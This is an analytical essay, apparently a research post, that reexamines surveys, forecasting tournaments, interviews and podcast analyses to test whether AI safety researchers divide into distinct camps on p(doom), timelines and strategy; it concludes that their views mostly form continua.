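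The answers to the first question have a gap like the one camps should produce, but it disappears when the question changes slightly. On the first question, thirty-one people answered 30% or less, twelve answered 48% or more, and nobody answered in between. On the second, three people answered 35% or 40% and five answered exactly 50%. Six people who answered 30% or less on the first question answered 50% or more on the second.

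One of them, who works at MIRI, answered 26% and then 66%. This person reasoned that someone might solve alignment but the builders of the first powerful system might not use the solution, that making a system safe might always reduce its capability too much, or that the problem might have no solution. Another answered 20% and 90%, because technical research seemed necessary but nowhere near sufficient. It's hard to call either of them an optimist based on the first answer.

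Hartigan's dip test doesn't find two peaks on either question. With 43 people, the dip has to exceed roughly 0.075 to be significant at the 5% level, and it is 0.07 on the first question and 0.06 on the second. Even those figures come more from rounding than from the gap, since six people answered exactly 20% to the first question. If you spread the rounded answers over the values they probably stand for, the dip on the first question falls to about 0.04, less than a flat distribution typically gives. With so few people, though, the test would miss moderately separated camps.

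Rounding alone can change the apparent number of peaks. On the second question, 31 of the 43 answers are multiples of 5%. The table counts those 43 answers in bars of equal width on the log-odds scale (a factor of 3 in the odds), except for the open-ended bars at the top and bottom. The two columns differ only in where they place answers that fall exactly on a boundary, such as 10% or 50%.

| Answer to the second question | Boundary answers go in the higher bar | Boundary answers go in the lower bar |
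|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | 2 | 2 |
| 3.6–10% | 2 | 7 |
| 10–25% | 13 | 8 |
| 25–50% | 8 | 13 |
| 50–75% | 12 | 7 |
| 75–90% | 1 | 2 |
| 90–96.4% | 4 | 3 |
| Above 96.4% | 1 | 1 |

The first column has two big peaks and a small one. The second has one big peak in the middle and a single respondent near the top. Anyone who presents a bar chart of p(doom) with two peaks should be able to explain how they handled answers of 50%.

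The same problem affected Bensinger's 2017 prediction that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would give a probability above 10% when asked something close to the first question. In the survey, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did, but five of the other eight answered exactly 10%. If he had written "at least 10%", the figure would have been 84% and he would have been right.

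### Does the employer predict the answer?

Bensinger plotted the answers by employer, and here there is something that looks more like a camp. These are the answers to the second question:

| Employer | Respondents | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 66–98% | 70% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 6–50% | 43% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 15–63% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2–30% | 26% |
| FHI | 10 | 10–56% | 15% |
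| Not stated | 16 | 3–95% | 35% |

The highest probability any OpenAI respondent gave was less than half the lowest any MIRI respondent gave. Both groups are tiny, and people chose whether to reply and whether to name their employer, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an accident. It fits the idea that MIRI is a group with its own view.

MIRI looks like one end of a range that other people also occupy, not a separate group. Ten people answered 66% or more to the second question. Five of them named MIRI as their employer, and the other five didn't name an employer, though some may have worked at MIRI. Answers from everyone who didn't name an employer are spread across nearly the whole scale, with no obvious break. The five who named MIRI also differed widely on the first question, with answers from 26% to 98%.

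In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), Bensinger described one camp that thinks the risk is extremely high and another that thinks it is medium-sized. On the second question of his own survey, 26 people gave medium-sized answers of between 10% and 50%, and five gave extremely high ones of 90% or more. Another eight answered between 56% and 80%, so more people fell between the two camps than in the more pessimistic one.

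People in the field may also overestimate how many extreme pessimists there are. A participant in a forum discussion guessed that about 35% of those working full-time on alignment out of concern about existential risk would put the probability of doom above 80%. In Bensinger's survey, three of the 27 respondents (11%) who said they had done a lot of technical safety research gave an answer above 80% to either question. The guess came later than the survey and concerned a somewhat different population, so it may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests.

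In 2022 Bensinger also made a chart of public figures' estimates. It looked bimodal, but he has called it out of date. Even if it were current, it would be weak evidence about researchers, because holding an extreme view helps make someone a public figure in this debate.

### One distribution, two shapes

Whether a distribution has one peak or two can depend on the scale of the axis. On a probability scale, 1% and 2% are as far apart as 50% and 51%. On a log-odds scale, which plots the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), one in a million is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 99%. The probability scale squeezes very low answers together at one end and very high answers together at the other, so either group can look like a distinct faction.

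The effect can produce two peaks even when opinions form a single bell curve on the log-odds scale. If that curve is centred at 50% and its standard deviation is above 1.41 (the square root of 2), the same opinions plotted as probabilities have a peak on each side of the middle. A curve centred elsewhere needs a somewhat larger spread. The answers to Bensinger's second question have a standard deviation of about 1.8 on the log-odds scale, almost exactly the point at which a single bell curve with their average would start to show a second peak, at around 80%. Such a curve would put nine or ten of the 43 people at 70% or above and about three at 90% or above. The actual counts were nine and five. The Summit answers vary less, so the scale alone wouldn't give them a second peak.

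An online poll that offered four ranges of p(doom) similarly appeared to have two modes, at the lowest and highest ranges. One reader pointed out that these two ranges are unbounded on the log-odds scale, while the middle two are bounded, and thought the votes fitted a single, very broad bell curve centred on about 8%. Such a curve puts about a third of people below 1% and a sixth above 90%.

The clearest real example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022 with experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among the 29 AI experts and 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters.

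About half the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. On a logarithmic scale, those estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, but on a linear scale they bunch together, which makes these forecasters look like a camp of sceptics who agree with each other. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates were spread roughly evenly on the logarithmic scale between one in a thousand and near certainty. A few participants answered exactly zero, which a logarithmic scale can't show.

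The better scale depends on the question. Log-odds suit questions about evidence, because a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting odds. Probabilities matter more for many decisions, since one in a million and one in ten million usually justify the same response. A gap in the estimates is better evidence of camps than a peak, because a range that nobody chose is empty on both scales, even if it looks wider on one.

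It's also doubtful whether very small estimates mean much. In a related test, members of the public gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 30 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events. If a change in format can move the answer this far, people who answer "one in a million" and people who answer "2%" may differ mostly in how they turn a vague feeling into a number. One tournament participant suspected a milder version of this among the forecasters, who may have taken the published estimates of around 10% in the background material as the "doomer" figure and not wanted to go above it.

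Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" participants put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study, which is some evidence that the disagreement is stubborn. But because the study recruited people for their disagreement, it was bound to find two groups, and it can't show how many people hold views in between.

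### Do people bunch around different catastrophes?

Ngo's earlier map separates some groups by the catastrophe they fear, not by p(doom). Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, tested something close to this. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% among six explanations:

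- a single hostile system that quickly takes over the world
- many AI systems that learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about
- a war that AI makes worse
- deliberate misuse
- something else

The median answers were close together, at 10% to 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". Individual answers varied much more. Every named scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance between a person's answer and the mean (the mean absolute deviation) was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option.

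Clarke and colleagues calculated that if the respondents formed six equal camps and each camp put 100% on its own favourite option, the average deviation from the mean would be about 28 points. The real figure is well below that, which rules out camps that certain but not more moderate ones. If each camp instead put 60% on its favourite and 8% on each of the other five options, the mean for every option would be 16.7%. One respondent in six would be 43.3 points above it and the other five would be 8.7 points below, so the average deviation would be 14 points, in the middle of the range that the survey found.

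The quartiles rule out more. In that imaginary population, five people out of six give any one option 8%, so its lower and upper quartiles are both 8%. In the survey, the quartiles were at least 15 points apart for every option. For the single hostile system, they were 5% and 20%. Making some camps bigger doesn't fix this, because an option's upper quartile rises above 8% only if about a quarter of the respondents favour it, and that can be true of at most four of the six options. If there are six camps, their members must disagree a good deal about the options that aren't their favourite.

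These numbers would more easily fit two broad camps, one fearing misaligned AI and the other fearing what people do with it. The median respondent put a total of 50% on the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control. Most respondents could be near 50%, or half could be at 20% and half at 80%. The published results are abbreviated and give only the median for this total, so they don't rule out such a split.

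The respondents didn't seem very attached to their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random, and 69% said they had lowered their probability for the single hostile system since entering the field. People in a camp can change their minds, but dividing respondents into camps is less useful if most of them have changed their positions.

The same survey also asked for p(doom). The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%, both lower than for Bensinger's second question a few months later. A smaller share of the earlier survey's respondents worked at MIRI (one of the 43 who named an employer, against five of 27 in Bensinger's survey). The earlier survey also offered a list of answers, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal, while Bensinger's left a blank for the number. So even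 the location of the main peak is uncertain.

### The polls of July 2026

At the end of July 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, launched polls on controversial questions in alignment. CaML published the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*. A panel of 14 researchers rated 14 statements from -5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum then voted on those statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes in all.

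CaML describes the votes on one statement, "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community", as showing "two opposing camps". The standard deviation was 3.1, the highest of any statement among the forum voters. That isn't enough to distinguish two camps from a continuum, because votes spread evenly over all 11 points would have a standard deviation of 3.2, and two equal camps at -3 and +3 would have one of 3.0. The shape of the distribution might distinguish them.

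Some of the disagreement was probably about the word "neglected". CaML noticed that those who agreed tended to mean neglected relative to the moral stakes, while those who disagreed tended to compare the field with ordinary opinion, which gives non-human suffering even less attention, so both groups can be right. When the polls opened, one reader complained that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and another said they changed an answer after learning what a question meant.

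The panel and the forum voters also disagreed about whether additional work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than additional work on existential risks. The panel leaned towards yes (+1.2) and the voters towards no (-1.2). But a reader pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two others focused on suffering, a mix very different from that of alignment research as a whole. CaML accepted the criticism. The difference between the two groups therefore mostly reflects whom CaML invited onto the panel.

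## Do "doomer" and "prosaic" match what researchers answer?

A label is informative if people with different labels answer differently and people with the same label answer alike. Suppose "doomers" had an average p(doom) of 50% and "prosaic" researchers one of 20%, but individual answers in both groups ranged from 5% to 95%. You couldn't accurately predict someone's answer from their label. If the averages of two equally sized groups differed by half a within-group standard deviation, a big enough survey would easily detect the gap, but the label would account for only 6% of the variation in answers.

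None of the surveys covered here asked safety researchers whether they were doomers, prosaic researchers or members of any other camp, so their data can't be used to test whether those labels match researchers' answers. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger recorded whether people did technical safety research, strategy research, both or neither. Field sorted experts into AI safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. These categories describe jobs, and people with the same job can belong to different camps. Asking about camps directly might not work well either, since few people would call themselves doomers and "prosaic" may now describe nearly everyone.

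That leaves an indirect test, which is whether the opinions that supposedly go with each label turn up in different people.

### The AE Studio survey

The most useful data on this question come from early 2024, when AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that they recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong. Respondents rated each statement about the field twice on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first as "I think X" and later as "I think the community believes X".

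Respondents found evaluations and interpretability the most promising research directions. Evaluations test what a model can and will do, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside it. The survey's "prosaic" category, which included eliminating deception, editing models and making their goals more robust, came second. Having AI systems solve alignment came third, and theoretical work, such as designing provably safe systems, came last.

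Evaluations and interpretability are also prosaic by the usual definition, because they study current models, so prosaic work took both of the top two places. AE Studio had no obvious reason to want this result, since it promotes neglected approaches that it expects would mostly count as theory. A representative of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, commented that its applicants and interested mentors for summer 2024 also preferred understanding existing models to controlling AI or having it solve alignment, and ranked theory last.

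More than 60% of respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". They also generally thought that alignment research wasn't on track to solve the problem before AGI, and that current research left many plausible approaches unexplored.

These results may not represent the field well. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each respondent with current grant funding, and the donations imply that there were 93 of them. Most of the sample was under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and roughly 40% had been involved for two years or more. In the comments on AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version that also covers effective altruists, one reader who had given up on the questionnaire halfway guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior and less involved. AE Studio replied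 that about 80% had some funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. Both could be right, since someone 15 months into a first grant would count towards both of AE Studio's figures, and the reader might still consider that person junior.

Recruitment may also have favoured one training programme, AI Safety Camp. One respondent commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that they had heard of the survey in the camp's Slack workspace and filled it in largely for the donation, as the camp was short of money at the time. They were unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations, though only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

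A bigger problem for testing "doomer" is that the survey may have missed staff at MIRI and Pause AI, the two organisations best known for wanting to slow AI down. Respondents named OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood, METR, FHI and about 20 other employers, but not those two. Some MIRI or Pause AI staff may have answered without naming an employer. If none did, the survey found majority support for slowing AI down even without them.

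### Supporting both empirical work and a pause

aog's map puts supporters of a pause in one scene and prosaic researchers in the other. If those were two opposed camps, a survey dominated by people who favour prosaic work should have found little support for a pause. It found a majority.

Survey totals can show that some respondents hold both views. If 60% support a pause and 70% rate evaluations as promising, at least 30% do both, because the two figures add up to 130%. The 70% is only an illustration, but any figure above 40% would mean some respondents do both, and the most popular research direction in a survey very likely had that much support.

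They can't show how large the overlap is. With the same illustrative figures, it could be from 30% to 60% of respondents, and it would be 42% if the two opinions were unrelated. An overlap near 30% would mean that supporters of a pause were less likely than other respondents to favour evaluations, which is roughly what the two-camp picture predicts. An overlap near 60% would mean that nearly all of them favoured evaluations. AE Studio released the anonymised answers with a tool for exploring them, so anyone can count the overlap, but its write-ups don't report how many people held both views.

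Even an exact count would need careful interpretation, because both survey items are imprecise. A person can think interpretability is the best of several bad options and still expect it to fail. That person would look prosaic on one item, but most people would call them a doomer.

The pause item also combines two questions. A commenter on the forum pointed out that "pausing" and "dramatically slowing" are different policies, but respondents could give only one answer. Berg and colleagues replied that they had wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace of progress acceptable, and that the item wasn't suitable for anyone who wanted to separate the two policies. But aog's division depends on separating them. Someone who wants new safety rules that would slow the companies by a year and someone who wants to shut them down could both agree with the statement.

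Experience made some difference. The respondent from the AI Safety Camp workspace used the tool to compare people who had published a paper on alignment with those who hadn't, and found that about 55% of the first group and 75% of the second supported a pause or slowdown. In a sample of this size, a 20-point gap would arise by chance only about one time in 50, although someone browsing many comparisons will find a few like that anyway. The difference is one of degree, since both groups leaned towards a pause or slowdown.

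### Personality and the pause

AE Studio also asked standard psychological questions about personality, moral values, self-control and attitudes to risk. Berg and colleagues then trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict each person's answers about alignment from their psychological scores. It did significantly better than chance on various alignment questions.

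A smooth trend is enough for better-than-chance prediction, so such prediction isn't evidence for separate camps of anxious and relaxed people. For the pause question, the most important predictor was how much a person values liberty, meaning individual freedom and resistance to government control. Liberty scores were roughly normally distributed, with a slight lean towards liberty. If that trait strongly shapes views on a pause, it should spread them along a continuum, since the trait has no gap in the middle.

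The individual relationships also look weak. The write-up reports that people who discount future rewards more heavily were more favourable to theoretical work, with a correlation of 0.19. That accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and with 125 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.35. AE Studio measured many traits and many opinions, so a few correlations of this size would appear by chance alone. Berg and colleagues describe the project as exploratory and call for replication.

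### What 17 interviews add

Interviews show which views a person holds together better than survey totals do. Euan McLean interviewed 17 people for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published through the research group FAR AI. Their favourite research directions match those in AE Studio's results. Six people chose mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, while two others opposed it. Four chose evaluations based on a model's outward behaviour, and four chose governance work.

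Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments for AI risk, namely Yudkowsky's and those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That sounds like a prosaic camp criticising a doomer camp, but several interviewees held mixtures of views that don't fit either label:

- Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work, on the grounds that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He also thought that the best work had since become entirely empirical. His main fear was that models would deceive their makers, and he saw interpretability as the only way to rule this out.
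- Alex Turner would have preferred AI progress to be naturally slower, but opposed the proposals for a pause, which he saw as a panicked response to baseless threat models.
- Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies. He also wanted the field to seek compromises with its opponents, including advocates of open-source AI.
- Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at around 5%. She opposed a pause and wanted more open-source AI.

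Turner's answer and the interview totals both show why AE Studio's pause item is hard to interpret. Turner wanted one half of it, in a sense, and rejected the other. Three interviewees wanted to slow AI development in some way. When a pause came up as a possible mistake, one of the 17 favoured it and three thought campaigning for one was bad. Most of the others didn't discuss it. McLean warns that interviewees who aren't counted as holding a view didn't necessarily disagree with it, because no topic came up in every interview.

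McLean had expected more agreement, and concluded that the field was more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Some of the disagreement he found is due to his looking for people with diverse opinions and backgrounds. But a field can disagree on many questions without dividing into factions, if different people side together on each question. The mixed views described above are compatible with that, though four people picked for their mixed views can't show how common such views are.

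Nobody from MIRI took part. McLean approached some of its staff, but none was available. He calls this especially problematic because many interviewees criticised MIRI. The sample was chosen for its range of opinion, but it left out the people most often called doomers.

### What researchers get wrong about each other

The AE Studio respondents were right about their colleagues' research priorities and wrong about much else.

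| Question | What respondents tended to think | What they expected the community to think |
|---|---|---|
| Which research is most promising? | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | The same order |
| Will AGI arrive within five years? | Did not expect it | Expects it |
| Do alignment and capabilities work exclude each other? | No | Yes |
| Will there be significant progress on alignment before AGI? | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not very hopeful |
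| Should the field be more multidisciplinary? | Yes (more than 55% agreed) | Lukewarm |

("Capabilities work" means making AI systems more powerful. Two respondents found the statements about it unclear, and the answers about AGI are from early 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the same people think now.)

Respondents' mistakes about AGI, capabilities and progress all leaned toward the stereotype of a doomer. They imagined a community with shorter timelines, more hostility to capabilities research and less hope than they had themselves. But they knew that this community liked prosaic research. The typical respondent therefore seems to have pictured colleagues as doomers who did prosaic research, and was right only about the research. The forum participant who guessed that 35% of alignment researchers put the probability of doom above 80% may have made a similar mistake.

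Psychologists use the term "false polarisation" for when people overestimate how far apart two groups are. In American politics, for instance, Democrats and Republicans commonly believe that the other party's voters hold more extreme views than they do. AI safety may have the same problem, but the survey didn't measure it. Respondents predicted the views of the community as a whole, which shows whether they misjudge the average but not how far apart they think the camps are. To measure false polarisation, researchers would have to ask respondents which side they are on, have each side predict the other's answers, and compare the predicted gap with the real one.

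Berg and colleagues describe the results as a false consensus effect. That term normally means assuming that other people agree with you, but on these questions the typical respondent assumed that others disagreed. A better term is "pluralistic ignorance", which means that many people privately hold a view and each thinks the others don't share it. If that happened here, it would help explain why talk of camps persists, because researchers who think their own moderate views are unusual will think the field is more extreme than it is.

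Alternatively, the respondents may have described the community correctly but been unusual members of it. Something like this probably happened in AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists, who rated AI and existential risk as causes at 3.84 out of 5 and predicted that their community would rate them at 4.43. A commenter cited a larger survey in which AI risk was among the top priorities of the most engaged effective altruists, including more than 800 people working directly on such causes. AE Studio accepted that its respondents' predictions were closer than their own ratings to the larger survey's 2020 results, but pointed out that the two surveys used different questions.

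The same could be true of the alignment survey. Someone asked about "the alignment community as a whole" may think of its most prominent voices, including people at MIRI, and few or none of those people seem to have answered. In that case, the predictions would be about other people and wouldn't show a mistaken view of the respondents.

### What people hear in public

If researchers picture the field as more extreme than it is, public debate is a likely source. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risks in episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models extracted each guest's conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. Models then classified each conclusion as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.

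Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and only 16 (8%) were neutral. The neutral share was 15% for conclusions about jobs, 34% for human relationships and 20% across all topics. Koçak and colleagues call existential risk the most polarised topic in their material.

Sorting guests into three categories would tend to produce this picture of two camps with almost nobody in between even if their views formed a continuum, because the categories don't record how optimistic or pessimistic each guest is. Two guests who both put p(doom) at 10% could end up on opposite sides if one said that the danger is manageable and the other said that it's far too high to ignore. A third guest at 95% would be grouped with the second, even though the second guest's estimate is the same as the first's. In Bensinger's 2021 survey, where people could write any number,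 plenty of answers fell in the middle.

Koçak and colleagues also counted conclusions rather than people, so a guest who drew several conclusions was counted several times. Some guests drew both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. When Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, they had to discard 40 pairs because both conclusions came from the same person.

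A podcast host also has good reasons to choose famous guests with strong opinions. Someone who thinks the risk is perhaps 15% and depends on many things would be less entertaining for three hours. The study's main example pairs Yann LeCun, who concluded that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Another pairs the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky. Most of the podcast's guests aren't AI safety researchers, and the range from Andreessen to Yudkowsky is much wider than the range within the field. According to Tech Brew (2025), a survey of AI researchers in general also found hopes and fears that were broader and more complex than the public debate suggests.

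Some of the division is real, since the optimistic and pessimistic guests mostly did contradict each other on existential risk. The models also classified each pair of conclusions by whether one speaker could consistently hold both. They classified 82% of the pairs on existential risk as inconsistent, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. Two doctoral students who checked a sample of the extracted arguments accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, but their check did not cover the optimistic and pessimistic labels.

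The guests disagreed mostly about how AI will develop. Koçak and colleagues traced each disagreement to its roots. For existential risk, about 40% of the roots were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were about values. It's a little surprising, then, that in the AE Studio survey a moral value was the best predictor of support for a pause. Both results can be true, because a pause is a policy and not a forecast, and because the arguments people give may not be the reasons they hold their views. Koçak and colleagues make the second point about their own material.

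Guests on the same side also argued differently from one another, even though the podcast seems well suited to producing two camps. The most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers, a small fraction of the reasoning behind 106 pessimistic conclusions. The most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, appeared in 10 chains. In all, the models catalogued 70 different causal stories on the two sides.

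## How closely do timelines, pessimism and preferred strategies go together?

If the field has camps, a person's answer on timelines, p(doom) or strategy should predict their answers on the other two. Surveys provide a fair amount of evidence on how timelines relate to p(doom), less on how timelines relate to strategy, and surprisingly little on how p(doom) relates to strategy, which is the relationship aog's map of the field depends on.

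### Timelines and p(doom)

There are two good reasons to expect shorter timelines to go with a higher p(doom). First, an early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment or pass laws. Second, surveys usually ask about catastrophe by a fixed date such as 2100, and AI that arrives in 2095 has only five years to cause one. Suppose two people agree that AGI, if it comes this century, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2100. The one who is certain it will come this century should answer 20%, and the one who gives it even odds should answer 10%.

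Short timelines could also be a reason for less pessimism. AGI that arrives within a few years will probably resemble today's language models, and someone who finds those fairly easy to steer might worry more about a later, stranger kind of AI.

In the Summit survey of February 2026, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher p(doom). The correlation between p(doom) and the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI was -0.25, which means the two answers share about 6% of their variance. Knowing an attendee's AGI year therefore hardly helps to predict their p(doom). The standard deviation of p(doom) was 24.2 percentage points, and the errors from the best straight-line prediction based on AGI year would still have a standard deviation of 23.4 points.

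The middle half of the AGI forecasts ran from 2031 to 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of a little under four years. Each year later that people expected AGI therefore goes with a p(doom) about 1.6 points lower. On average, people who expected AGI in 2036 would be about 8 points less pessimistic than people who expected it in 2031, but people who gave the same year would differ from each other by far more than that.

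With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about -0.48 to 0.01, so the true correlation among people like these could be moderate or zero. If two equal camps fully explained a correlation of -0.25, the formula in the earlier worked example would put them only 1.2 standard deviations apart on each question. More than a quarter of each camp's members would then be closer to the other camp's average than to their own. Even at the strong end of the interval, the gap would be 1.9 standard deviations, just under the gap needed to produce two peaks.

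The link between timelines and risk estimates is probably weak partly because of how the survey defined AGI. It asked about AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. One attendee said that a question about computer jobs alone would have moved their dates one to three years earlier. Half the sample's dates fall within a five-year span, so disagreements about robots can obscure a link between risk estimates and when people expect AI to be able to do cognitive work.

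### What a worried sample hides

Who attended probably matters more, because a narrow range of views weakens a correlation. No respondent gave an AGI year later than 2045 or a p(doom) below 5%. People who expect AGI late and think it will be harmless have little reason to attend a summit on existential security.

If the relationship in the wider field had the same slope and the same scatter around it, but AGI years were twice as spread out, the correlation would be -0.46 instead of -0.25. With three times the spread, it would be -0.61. These illustrative figures are generous, because the same slope can't hold indefinitely. If p(doom) kept falling by 1.6 points for each year later that AGI is expected, it would reach zero in the mid-2050s, and many machine-learning researchers have expected full automation much later than that.

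The arithmetic reason for a correlation also doesn't apply in the Summit sample. If everyone sees at least even odds of AGI by 2045, nearly everyone must think it very likely by 2100, so hardly anyone will have a low p(doom) on the grounds that AGI might not come in time. The argument about time to prepare still applies, but on this evidence it doesn't separate the attendees much.

### Broader surveys

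A wider sample should therefore show a stronger relationship. The obvious source is the series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 about both timelines and risks. The main text gives no correlation between the two, but the anonymised answers are public, so anyone could calculate one.

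The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys don't suggest a tight connection between timelines and pessimism. In 2022, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved to 2047. But the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Respondents gave these probabilities on the assumption that such machines would exist at some point, so the arithmetic reason doesn't apply here either. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and the 2022 one only two, but researchers from the original two answered much like everyone else.

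In one comparison between groups, shorter timelines did go with greater pessimism, as expected. Grace (2025) notes in *FAQ* that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level machines sooner than other respondents did and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. But people who studied on different continents differ in many ways, and their timelines may have nothing to do with the difference in pessimism. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace described those results as "coming soon" in the same post.

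The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

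Some of the tournament's participants had answered similarly in a follow-up survey. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the superforecasters who took the follow-up had given a median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.225% in the tournament. When the follow-up told them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. For the AI experts who took it, the figures were 2% and 6%. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters tripled their estimate to 3%. So an early arrival looks dangerous by 2100 partly because it leaves more years for something to go wrong.

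These results compare two scenarios as judged by the same forecaster, so they don't show whether forecasters with shorter timelines have a higher p(doom). Even if every member of the panel believed that rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely, the members who expect rapid progress could have the same p(doom) as the rest if they also had more faith in alignment research. The institute could check whether timelines and p(doom) are correlated, since it asked the same panel for AGI dates a month earlier. Its post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050, assuming AGI comes this century, but neither post relates people's dates to their risk estimates.

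### Timelines to what?

The 2023 study that brought together "skeptical" and "concerned" forecasters suggests that the answer depends on which event the timelines are for. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 88%. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by the same year were 0.12% and 20%, so disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming this century can't explain the gap. (Disagreement about when in the century might explain some of it.)

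The two sides also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Timelines and pessimism go together about as closely as they could here, but the question is nearly about loss of control, so it measures nearly the same thing as p(doom).

People's p(doom) depends partly on the period they are asked about. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30%, but they spread that risk over the whole period, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. In a survey with a deadline of 2100, some pessimists with long timelines will therefore look like optimists. That would make timelines and p(doom) look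 more closely related than they would without a deadline. The study was too small and selective to show how common such views are.

### Timelines and preferred strategy

A person who expects AGI in three years has little reason to support a research programme that needs ten, or to train students who will finish their doctorates too late. People with short timelines should therefore favour quick work on current models and emergency policy. They could still disagree about which policy to pursue, because some might conclude that only a pause will give enough time and others that nobody could negotiate one before AGI arrives.

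Respondents to the Summit survey rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from -2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The average for takeover by misaligned AI was -0.14, a slight lean towards fewer. According to the write-up, respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

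A smooth trend would look the same. Suppose the years in which people expect AGI form a single bell curve centred on 2033, with a standard deviation of 3.7 years. Suppose also that support for work on misaligned AI falls steadily as the expected year gets later, with a correlation of -0.4, and that the answers on resources have a standard deviation of one point. If you split this population at 2033, the early half's answers average +0.18 and the late half's average -0.46. The table compares this trend with a population made up of two parties, each with its own fixed average.

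| Expected year of AGI | Average support under a smooth trend | Average support with two parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | +0.40 | +0.18 |
| 2030 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| 2032 | -0.03 | +0.18 |
| 2034 | -0.25 | -0.46 |
| 2036 | -0.46 | -0.46 |
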